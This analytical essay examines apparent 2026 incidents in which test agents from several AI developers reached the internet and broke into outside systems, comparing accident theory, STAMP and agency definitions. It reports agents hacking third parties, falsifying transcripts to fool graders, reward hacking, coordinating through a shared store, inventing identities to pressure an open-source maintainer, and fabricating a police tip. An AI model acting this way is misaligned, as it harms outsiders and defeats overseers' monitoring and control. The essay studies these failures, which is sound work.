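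Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in these incidents. It thinks an ordinary product decision probably contributed to the alignment failure. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. Staff found the version without those exercises more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

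### The model that tried to quit

While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set of runs that its July search had missed, including a January case that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further case as severe as these four.

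The January model had accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abort because the task had become impossible, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the surrounding program. It tried to stop seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it found a way onto the internet, broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed that machine's settings and read one person's private information. It continued until it used up its token budget.

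This incident is the strongest evidence in the collection for the accident view. The model asked eight times to be let off, which a system determined to reach its goal does not do. But the faulty command does not explain all of its behavior, because an agent that cannot leave can also do nothing, or write that it is stuck and wait. The model almost always described the outside machines as part of the exercise, and it never questioned whether it had permission to attack them.

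Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. OpenAI had confined METR's earlier inquiry to a window of less than three weeks.

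### One testing firm, three developers

Irregular's tests also led to incidents with other companies' models. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed a second case, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were mistakenly given internet access in an Irregular test and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Nearly the same thing happened with Opus 4.7.

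Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. In a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), the company said its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" in a manner similar to the cases at other companies. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reported that Meta attributed the model's internet access to an error by its evaluation partner. These reports don't show what the model took its target to be or whether it would have stopped, so Meta's case does little to help classify the incidents.

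The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sums up the pattern as "Three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and locates the problem in the supply chain for evaluations. This is hard to dispute as an account of how the models got out. Models from three developers reached the open internet through the same firm's tests, so the tests are the first thing to inspect. The models' behavior after that varied much more. One tried to quit, another stopped when it saw a real company's name, and Mythos 5 explained away nearly everything it saw. The Next Web also acknowledges the role of the model's behavior, describing a system that behaved as instructed "on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence".

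### The AI Security Institute's open test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters, as OpenAI had in its own test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long sequence by one agent.

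In that sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

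AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and shut everything down within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the sequence its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically instructed to deceive.

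This incident is directly relevant to Anthropic's July explanation because the same model misbehaved in a test where the internet connection was intentional. Anthropic's finding that Claude never tried to conceal anything does not cover this incident, because the September assessment left out AISI's test. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario.

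The set-up was faulty here too. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within its limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against outsiders. Lemieux and Abouzeid see the same structure in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents: an agent has a goal, finds the approved route blocked and substitutes its own. That fits most of the cases, but AISI reports that in some runs the agent went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. A blocked route makes this behaviour more likely, perhaps much more likely, but the behaviour can evidently occur without one.

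Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected the summer's events were a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the new models were, rather than accidents or signs of agency. AISI's report makes this harder to believe, because the institute has no model to sell and the incident embarrassed it.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's next disclosure, on 9 October, concerned milder behaviour in more ordinary settings. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use. Models had also exploited basic software flaws on outside servers and accessed data that its owners offered only for a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic called all this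 behaviour "unintended", while Moon (2026) had a harsher headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of visiting randomly selected web pages, making up example tasks and performing them. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The police system marked the tip, dated 18 July, as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

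Haiku 4.5's instructions forbade it to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. This looks like the most familiar kind of accident, in which a system follows badly written instructions literally. The task had no flag to capture and no obstacle to get around. The model filled in a form because that is a normal thing to do on a web page, and it made up the contents.

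The October cases, however, weaken Anthropic's September assurance that the misaligned behaviour in its four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later the company reported unauthorised workarounds from its own internal use and a fabricated witness statement from a test unrelated to hacking. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) notes that Anthropic judged these actions less severe than the earlier incidents, which seems right. Still, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

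### The cases side by side

In this table, the column on belief records what the models wrote in their reasoning or answered when questioned.

| Case | Was isolation broken or open? | What did the model believe about its target? | Whose goal was it serving? | Did it conceal anything? | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | Broken | Real and off limits | The assigned test and its grader; some agents also served the group | Yes: some falsified transcripts or disguised malicious code | A few refused; most continued until something outside stopped them |
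| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | Part of the exercise | Assigned task | No sign of it | Tried to abort eight times, but attacked and ran until its budget was gone |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | Real, but part of the exercise | Assigned task | No sign of it | No: it lost access |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Simulated, after briefly suspecting otherwise | Assigned task | No sign of it | No: the session timed out |
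| Anthropic, research model | Open by mistake | Simulated, then real | Assigned task | No sign of it | Yes, after breaking into one system |
| AISI, mainly Mythos 5 | Open on purpose | Uncertain | Assigned task | Yes: false identities and edited activity | No: AISI ended the runs |
| Meta | Open by mistake | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 police tip | Open on purpose | Unclear | Assigned task, loosely worded | It invented a sighting, but there is no sign that it hid this from Anthropic | Not applicable: a single submission |

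## What is the case for calling these events engineering accidents?

The case for calling these events accidents begins with the fact that, in nearly all of them, people made mistakes before any model misbehaved. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared store and a shared login, Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about an internet connection, and AISI gave some of its agents a badly configured prompt. Outside experts were quick to make this case. "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward told Scientific American after OpenAI's disclosure. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes another expert, Buckley, as saying that the models "didn't develop their own agenda".

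Every large organisation makes mistakes, and very few of them lead to a break-in at another company, so a list of mistakes doesn't explain much by itself. Accident theory is an attempt to explain when small faults combine into large harm, and the record of the OpenAI case is detailed enough to test the theory.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve was signaled to close, whether or not it closed, so the operators believed it was shut. Another instrument appeared to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The individual faults were small, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

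The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system has complex interactions, in his terms, when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled when each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident that no single fault explains, however careful its staff are. Perrow called such accidents "normal" to mean that they follow from the system's design, not that they are common.

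The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this theory to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack clearly involved complex interactions. Engineers had installed the package store to deliver software, and agents used it as a meeting place. More surprisingly, OpenAI had trained the agents' main model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open, so a fault in the network changed what the model learned. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to become administrators of the store again.

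Tight coupling fits only the last part of these events. Once the agents were running commands at Hugging Face, they took over several clusters in half a day. But there was a lot of slack before that. Eight weeks passed between the first note on the board and the agents' return to the internet in July, and eleven days between the scanning alert and that return. "Normal accident" is also a rather generous description, because Perrow's theory is about accidents that even flawless management could not prevent, and OpenAI's management was not flawless. The company already used automated monitors to read the chains of thought in many of its training runs, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

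### The OpenAI incident as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which focuses less on coupling and more on management. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. STAMP starts from safety constraints, or limits that a system must stay within, such as "test agents must not reach outside computers". An accident happens when the system's controls fail to enforce a constraint, even if nothing breaks.

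The controls form a loop. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process. Sensors report what the process is doing, and the controller decides what to do next. Because the controller can't see the process directly, it relies on its beliefs about the process, which Leveson calls the process model. At Three Mile Island, the operators' process model was wrong because they believed an open valve was closed.

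STPA, the method of analysis that goes with STAMP, looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. The controller may fail to take a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time, or keep an action going for too long or too short a time. OpenAI's response contains examples of the first three kinds:

| When | What feedback arrived | What the people in control believed | What they did | What was unsafe about it |
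|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | Agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network, but the run could continue | Let it continue | A necessary action was missing |
| 5–7 July | An outage and an unauthorised administrator account | The store had a security problem | Repaired the store and restarted the tests | The restart was harmful |
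| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | At first, that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face | Stopped the runs | It came too late |

The responders in June had the essential facts, but those facts did not reach the leaders who dealt with the July outage. The leaders acted sensibly on an incomplete process model. They removed the shared login from new runs, closed the routes they knew about and restricted what agents could request from the store. This was a reasonable repair if the store was the thing to be controlled, but it did little to reduce the hazard if the agents were, because they had learned to look for one another and would do so again by other means.

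The stop was also slow to take full effect. Staff did not report until 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on 29 July they found one more version still running. In STAMP's terms, OpenAI had lacked an adequate actuator, the part of the loop that carries out the controller's decision. It is now building tools that let responders halt tests across the whole company by type of task or agent.

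Training was a second loop, in which the grader's scores were the developers' main feedback. OpenAI found that some of the probing that increased during training had earned rewards, so training was strengthening the behaviour that the sandbox was supposed to contain. A conventional investigation might have treated the network fault and the training fault separately. STAMP suits this case better than the other theory because it puts both faults in one diagram.

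### Newport's argument about unwatched text generators

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote two essays about the incidents before OpenAI published its technical report. His argument is about the design of the companies' systems, in which a language model chooses every step. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, he points out that such a model learned by guessing missing words, so its output is text that could plausibly have appeared in its training material.

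Text can be plausible without respecting any norms, and Newport thinks this is why chatbots invent quotations. A reader can ignore an invented quotation, but when the text drives a program with hacking tools, the program carries out plausible bad ideas. A junior engineer who has to break into a test server understands that the point is to assess the server, and would not steal the answers. For a language model, stealing the answers may be just another reasonable way to continue the text. Developers try to correct this in later training, but Newport considers that training too crude to instil human norms.

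Newport points out that Tesla's driving software, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) and Cicero (Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy) are all powerful, and none of them has gone rogue. He concludes that the trouble lies in letting a language model make the plans. He likens this to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, people blame whoever strapped on the trimmer. He calls running such a system for days without watching it "spectacularly negligent".

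The charge of negligence is well supported. *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* cites *Financial Times* reporting that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that some staff were unsurprised when one happened.

His explanation of the agents' behaviour holds up much less well. Hundreds of agents worked for days on the same problem, how to get a cheated answer past a grader, whereas agents that were merely producing unpredictable text would probably have gone wrong in scattered ways. OpenAI's report traces much of this behaviour to the rewards in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In its chain of thought, the agent asked whether this was allowed, then dismissed the question: "We just need solve. Fine." In another task, an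 agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent explored the machine, gave itself full administrative rights and changed the time, and it was rewarded for that too.

A model produces plausible text from the first stage of training onwards, so that tendency cannot by itself explain why the cheating increased during the second stage. A much older case supports this. About ten years ago, an agent OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. It contained no language model but, like the agents of 2026, was trained by reward. Newport's comparison with AlphaFold doesn't help much here, because AlphaFold cannot act on a network, however it makes its predictions.

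Newport's July essay makes two further claims that need correcting. He wrote that getting around restrictions and breaking into servers is exactly what ExploitGym systems are for. But Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that agents had also cheated on tasks unrelated to hacking, which caught researchers' attention because it suggested a wider habit. Newport also called malicious intent a nonsensical notion, given the models' "static architecture". A model's numbers don't change while it works, but a chess program still plays to win even though its numbers don't change during a game.

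None of this weakens the accident view. Rewarding an agent for cheating is a fault in the design of its training, so OpenAI's findings give the accident view a better explanation than Newport's. They also mean the fault is harder to repair. Engineers can close an open route to the internet in an afternoon, but learned cheating is spread across billions of numbers in the model, and nobody can inspect them to confirm that it is gone.

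### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the accident view before either of Newport's essays appeared. His post *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, begins by listing mitigating factors, such as the disabled guardrails and a possibly faulty sandbox. He also accepts that, in a sense, the AI did only what it was told, but he replies that this is "how misalignment was always going to work."

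He is thinking of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the whole world into paperclips. That AI follows its instructions too. For some years critics regarded the story as out of date. They said that language models have no goals and only imitate people, so a model that imitates a helpful assistant will be helpful. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write, replied that the lack of goals was temporary. Companies would want agents, so they would train models on tasks such as coding and hacking, and this training would bring goals back. A model might then aim to succeed at its current task, to repeat whatever had earned rewards before, or to gain abilities useful for success in general.

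OpenAI's report, published weeks later, described roughly this kind of training, so Alexander's forecast deserves some credit. In one respect, the facts were worse than he supposed. The agents' instructions ruled out every route but the specified weakness, whereas he had assumed they did not rule out stealing the answers from another company. The agents therefore departed from OpenAI's written instructions as well as its intent.

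His example of the second kind of goal is less convincing. Some versions of GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added one and one in about 5% of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had rewarded using the calculator. That looks more like a habit than a goal. Some of what the agents did in July may also have been habit. A model could try the package store when the internet is blocked because doing so worked in the past, without any particular aim.

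Alexander's argument is compatible with calling the incident an accident. The paperclip disaster is itself an accident by any ordinary definition, since nobody wanted it and the fault lies in how somebody specified the objective. Alexander rightly objects to concluding from "it did what it was told" that there is nothing to worry about. He also borrows Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control, and he puts the Hugging Face attack in the first group.

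### The Morris worm and the Boeing 737 MAX

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called the attack the most consequential hack since the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he only wanted to measure the network's size. A bug made the worm spread far too fast, and within hours it had reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Morris thought about sending a second worm to stop the first, but he had already lost control of it. A Cornell commission found that he had probably not intended the chaos, but that his design showed "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

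The foundation sees the worm as a valuable accident because it did limited harm and experts could take it apart and learn from it. One result was the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which started with four part-time workers and took years to become effective. The foundation argues that people should treat the messages OpenAI's agents left behind as a similar chance to learn, and even suggests welcoming such incidents. Perrow instead concluded from normal accidents that society might have to redesign some technologies or give them up. Which conclusion is right depends on how bad the next accident is likely to be, and the limited harm from the last one is poor evidence about that.

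The comparison partly explains what went wrong. Both experiments escaped their makers' control. The worm also erased traces of its activity because Morris had programmed it to, which shows that a program can hide what it is doing without having a will. But nobody at OpenAI wrote instructions for falsifying a transcript. Morris had also supplied every method the worm used to get into a machine, so it could not spread once administrators had closed those routes. OpenAI's agents soon found another route after the company closed the ones it knew about.

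The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer comparison in one respect, because its software must have seemed to the pilots to be fighting them. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases the flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor, which wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Investigators could trace this behavior to one rule and one false reading, so nobody supposes that the software had a will. The software only repeated a single response, whereas the agents in July kept changing their methods, and no comparable rule accounts for what they did.

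### Does accident theory fit a component that plans?

Safety engineers often treat failures as random. If each of two independent barriers fails once in a hundred times, both will fail together about once in ten thousand. This assumes that nothing is looking for a moment when a barrier is down. Suppose instead, for illustration, that an agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a gap on each attempt. If *p* is the chance per attempt and *n* the number of independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is about 63% for a thousand attempts and more than 99% for five thousand.

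OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Each could make many attempts, and the agents posted their discoveries where others could find them, so one success could help them all. OpenAI similarly warned that such a group may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that older methods of analysing hazards assume that components do not learn or adapt. They chose STAMP partly because it can handle systems that are dangerous even when every component does exactly what its makers intended. But they also say that their framework does not try to deal with alignment and does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents. It therefore leaves out much of what happened in July.

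The agents had something like a process model of their own, which included a grader's check that did not exist. Some agents tampered with the transcripts they expected the grader to read. So some of the agents that OpenAI was supposed to be controlling were trying to corrupt what they took to be the controller's sensors. A stuck valve can also mislead its operators, but it does so without having worked out what they look at.

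Accident theory can account for goal-directed agents. The accident model STAMP applies to security as well as safety, and security engineers have always assumed an intelligent opponent. An analyst could add the agents to the diagram as controllers with beliefs and actions of their own, and ask which constraints would hold against them. But anyone who draws that diagram has accepted that the agents' behaviour was directed at a goal. The word "accident" then describes the failure of the organisation around them. It fits that failure very well, but leaves open what kind of goal the agents had.

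### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They present AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, like electricity or the internet, rather than as a new species. They distinguish accidents from misalignment, in which a system works as designed or commanded but the design or command did not match what somebody intended. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and deception by AI as an engineering problem.

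They answer the paperclip maximiser argument by saying that organisations test technology before they trust it. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, which would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign" long before anyone let such a system make important decisions.

The essay was written before the events of 2026, so they are a fair test of this prediction. OpenAI did eventually shut the model down, lock it away and start redesigning its sandboxes and training. But the early failures came in May and June, and the shutdown came only after the agents had broken into another company. The essay also places the risks of AI mainly in deployment, when people put a system to practical use, but the agents did their damage in testing, which is supposed to catch such failures.

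Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that agents trained by reward to pursue one objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's agents were both ineffective and dangerous, which shows that an agent can badly misjudge what will help it and still be very good at breaking into computer systems. According to OpenAI, the agents spent days working on the grader without improving their scores, but gained administrator-level access to another company's servers along the way.

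The essay's argument about defence held up better. It argues that protection against misaligned AI should come mostly from ordinary security outside the model, the same kind that protects against human attackers. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the attack, and its staff shut the agents out without knowing whose they were or what their goal was.

### The quarrel over the word "accident"

Researchers were arguing about the word "accident" well before 2026. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most people sorted the risks into misuse, where somebody uses AI unethically, and accidents, where the system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding structural risk, meaning risk from the incentives and competition around a technology, which can push even careful people into dangerous choices.

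One example is the Uber test car that killed someone in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that too much braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineers might have helped a little, but they would have faced the same pressure.

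The 2026 incidents also reflect competition between AI companies. The *Financial Times* reporting that Newport cites described increasingly aggressive training methods at OpenAI "in its race against Anthropic". In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a professor there, similarly said that competition leaves a company little reason to impose safety controls on its own. That somewhat overstates the problem, since OpenAI did pause the reinforcement learning of its latest models at considerable cost, but it did so only after the attack.

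In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that "accident" suggests something unforeseeable, and so absolves people who should have known better and in some cases did. In the discussion below the post, he wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He thinks "misuse" is no better, because it suggests a villain. He expects reckless deployment by people who don't want a disaster but will accept some risk of one for a large personal benefit. He was writing about AI that might cause human extinction, but his point also applies to smaller harms.

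Several readers replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah said that people also call the 737 MAX crashes accidents while blaming the manufacturer. John Wentworth said that an industrial accident typically comes from an obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Byrnes also wanted to keep the word because newcomers tend to assume that a warning about AI catastrophe must be about bad people using AI, and he needed a way to say that the people who switched the system on might not want the result. Rob Bensinger thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor. He also disliked "recklessness", because developers who didn't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for somebody else.

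Byrnes and the others are right about how people ordinarily use the word "accident", though another reader noted that road safety experts now avoid it for Krueger's reason. Krueger makes the more important point that an event nobody intended may still have been foreseeable. Nobody intended the Hugging Face attack, but given the June alert and the reported warnings, people could have foreseen it. As the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* says of the misbehaviour that increased during training, "This was not that hidden." The word "autonomy", which people on the other side of the debate use, attracts the same suspicion. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, regards talk of the models' autonomy as a convenient way for OpenAI to escape responsibility.

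Cases can also be sorted by who wanted the outcome. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes the usual scheme. In misuse the people involved wanted the bad outcome, in misalignment the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and in an accident it happened through error, against the wishes of those in power. Grace doubts that this scheme helps much with concrete scenarios, and the Hugging Face attack supports that doubt. It was an accident, because OpenAI did not want the break-in and errors by its staff made it possible. But the agents did pursue the break-in, though only as a means to something else, so it was arguably misalignment too.

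Other classifications of AI risk separate organisational accidents, which careless institutions cause, from rogue AIs, which pursue harmful goals. The Foundation for American Innovation has published both views of the attack. The essay it published in August calls the attack a normal accident. *On the Loose* (2026), which it published fifteen days later, calls it an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", while noting that the models never left OpenAI's own machines.

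## What would make a system an agent with goals of its own?

People who argue about whether an AI system has "gone rogue" often disagree about what it takes to have a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed standards ranging from one so loose that a thermostat might qualify to one so strict that even small children do not. Two observers can therefore agree on everything OpenAI's agents did in July and still disagree about whether the agents wanted anything.

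### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the most generous standard for having goals in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on its materials and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on what its makers built it to do, which is how anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance involves treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance reliably gives the best predictions, and nothing further is required inside it.

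A chess program is the usual example. Nobody can follow its millions of calculations, but a player can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island is at the other extreme, because saying that it wanted to drain the reactor predicts nothing more than saying that it was stuck. A thermostat falls somewhere between. We can correctly predict that the heating will come on by assuming that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, but we can predict this just as easily from the wiring.

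OpenAI's agents resemble the chess program. Nobody can predict them from their billions of numbers, and from the design stance one would wrongly expect them to retrieve each flag through the one weakness OpenAI had told them to use. If they wanted a passing score and believed a grader would read their records, it makes sense that they kept working after they had computed the flag, and that some tried to falsify those records. But anyone can fit a goal to behaviour afterwards, and Dennett's standard is prediction. Someone who assumed this goal would also have failed to predict that some agents would ruin their own runs to help others.

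### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. (A policy is a rule for which action to take in which circumstances.) A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes this test, since it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe to show why results alone are poor evidence of a goal. The rock blocks the pipe as well as any plug, but it would do nothing if someone widened the pipe.

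"Discovering Agents" illustrates the definition with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is trying to get cheese starts heading left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the probability of slipping the wrong way rose to 0.75.

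An experimenter can also tell a goal from a means by breaking the link between them. Suppose the cheese now appears at random, regardless of where the mouse is. Changes to the ice then no longer affect what the mouse does, which shows that it cared about the right-hand square only because of the cheese.

The valve fails this test because it would have stuck open whether an open valve drained the core, cooled it or did nothing. The thermostat also fails. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room drops to 17, and the thermostat leaves the cooler running. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler.

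They treat most systems trained by reward in the same way. A system's weights are fixed once training ends, so it keeps doing what earned reward during training, even if different behavior would earn it now. On this view, the training process is an agent, but the finished system generally is not. Newport's remark about static architecture relies on a similar idea.

However, an agent built on a language model can pass the test by itself, because it can change its behaviour without changing its numbers. Each result becomes part of the text it works from, and a different result can lead to a different next step. OpenAI's agents switched to another route when one stopped working. When they read that the flag alone would not count, they stopped treating finding it as the end of the job. Strictly speaking, the test also requires running the same agent again with the facts changed.

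Passing the test would not show that the agent feels anything. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the causal definition and calls the result "functional agency", which concerns how a system behaves and leaves aside whether it has experiences.

### From adapting to intending

An agent that adapts to the effects of its actions may not intend all of them. On 4 July the agents' traffic took down the package store they depended on, which looks like a side effect, whereas their access to Hugging Face's servers looks intended. Several researchers have tried to turn this everyday distinction into a rule.

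In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. In one example, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The bystander would pull the lever even if this had no effect on the man, so they do not intend his death. In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. Here the bystander would have no reason to pull the lever unless the trolley hit him, so they intend the collision. Most people find it less permissible to pull the lever in the loop version.

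Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this approach, partly because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition can imply that an agent intends things it does not believe it can influence. In their version, an agent that chose action *a* intended outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would have been at least as good for it, provided that *o* was guaranteed to happen anyway:

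EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed)

EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent. A further condition keeps irrelevant extras out of *o*.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 30 (the numbers are invented). Burning it down gains him 70, and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If he were guaranteed the payout either way, he would do better to leave the garage alone, gaining 100 instead of 70, so he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed either way, he would still do better to burn the garage down, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew he would.

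The package store's outage is like Alice's car. If the outage had been certain to happen anyway, the agents would have had no reason to stop what they were doing. But if they had been certain to get the information about the grader anyway, they would have had much less reason to break into Hugging Face.

The rule covers means as well as ends, so a system given an ordinary errand can intend to resist being switched off. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready, because it needs to do each of these to finish the job.

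An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the system then acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model answered the question about aspirin. The researchers concluded that it had intended to get the ambulance called.

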